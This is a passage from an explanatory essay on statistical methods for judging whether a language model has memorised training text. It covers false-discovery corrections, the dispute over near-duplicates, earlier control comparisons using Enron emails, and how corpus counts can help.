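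If the researcher can tolerate a few false claims, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs far fewer unseen passages. It finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is no more than $r\delta/J$. The researcher then claims memorisation for the $r$ candidates with the smallest p-values, and on average no more than a share $\delta$ of these claims will be false. For example, with 1,000 candidates and $\delta$ at 5%, a researcher could claim 100 of them if the hundredth-smallest p-value were 0.5% or less. Cooper and colleagues discuss both corrections but don't apply them, because their experiments concern individual passages and overall rates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also requires breaking ties at random when many passages share a score of zero.

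If a candidate fails the test, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have memorised it in a way that this prompt or score doesn't reveal. The researchers found almost no evidence that Llama memorised text from *Killer Instinct*, but this doesn't prove that it memorised nothing from the book.

### The dispute over near-duplicates

Cooper and colleagues cite the deletion experiment as an example of work that treats extraction as unreliable evidence of memorisation. They object that near-duplicates count as training data, and they apply this in their own test by excluding from the controls any passage that has a close enough variant in the training data, with the researcher choosing how close.

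Liu and colleagues had reported the near-duplicates themselves and were addressing a narrower claim. Companies and courts often decide whether a text was in a training set by looking for shared runs of tokens, and the experiment shows that a model can complete a text that fails this check. The slides for their conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), include a page from a draft of the paper. There they still describe a completion as "strong evidence" that a sequence was in the training data, but caution against treating it as a guarantee under a definition based on exact overlap.

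The two groups disagree less than the criticism suggests, because both accept that most of the surviving completions came from variants of the deleted text. These cases undermine only the inference that one exact string was in the corpus, but claims about a single matching document often depend on that inference.

The near-duplicate objection doesn't cover every case. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for variants of six surviving sequences and found some for all six, but they accepted anything within 19 token edits of a 50-token sequence. Cooper and colleagues allow only five in their near-verbatim experiments. One of the six sequences lists the area of Raymond, Mississippi, and the two variants shown for it describe places in California and Maine with different areas. The model could have learned the layout from pages like these, but not the figures for Raymond, which it presumably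 copied from the prompt. This is an example of verbatim text without memorisation of the passage. Well-matched controls should catch such cases, because the model could fill in the same listing for a town it had never read about.

### Earlier checks on unseen text

Hayes and colleagues ran a simpler comparison when they introduced probabilistic extraction. They were concerned that a model might produce almost anything with enough attempts. They tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in its training data, and on 10,000 from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters, which they treated as unseen. Given 500,000 attempts at each email, the model would have had at least a 90% chance of producing the correct 50-token ending for 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the others.

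An ending meets that standard if a single attempt has about a 4.6 in a million chance of producing it. This is close to the threshold of 8.9 in a million that Cooper and colleagues later found for Wikipedia at a 0.1% error rate, even though the models and texts were different. The two sets of emails were only loosely matched, though. Colleagues at one company share signatures, disclaimers and forwarded messages, so their emails might be easier to complete than a mixed collection, even for a model trained on neither. Hayes and colleagues also used the comparison only to check their method, not to set a threshold.

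The error rate also depends on the extraction method. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a workshop paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to calculate false-positive rates for different methods. The stronger attacks it examines often find more apparently memorised text, but they also tend to have more false positives. At a fixed false-positive rate, some methods that need more computation extracted less than simple ones. A method may therefore extract more passages only because its standard of evidence is lower.

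### What the count can still add

The comparison with controls doesn't use the corpus count, so a passage that occurs once must meet the same threshold as one that occurs 10,000 times. Searching the corpus is still useful in several ways.

Researchers can check the control passages by searching the training data for close matches, then remove any passage that has one before setting the threshold. The search needs to allow for small differences. Publication dates alone would not have revealed the 12 contaminated Wikipedia passages.

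Researchers can also use the count to test whether a model memorises rare text in particular. They could sample training texts that occur once, ten times and a thousand times, and compare each group with unseen texts of the same kind. The Hubble experiments came close to this design, inserting texts into the training data at random and holding some back. Most researchers cannot train their own models, but they can sort existing training text by how often it occurs.

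To keep the error rate valid, a researcher has to choose the rare passages from the corpus before looking at the model's output. If the researcher instead generates a large amount of text, keeps the long matches with low counts, and compares them with randomly chosen controls, the comparison is unfair because only the matches were selected for appearing in the output. When the matches came first, a rough alternative is to search the same output for matches in a collection of text written after training. Long matches there that are not quotations of older text would roughly indicate how often the procedure finds matches by coincidence. The new collection would probably be much smaller than the training corpus, so the researcher would have to adjust for the smaller number of possible matches.

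A high score against good controls shows that the model memorised the passage or something very close to it, but not which document it came from. The number of matching documents helps to narrow that down. If a search that allows for near-duplicates finds only one document, that document is the likely source. If it finds 40 versions on 40 websites, the comparison with controls cannot identify which of them the model learned from.
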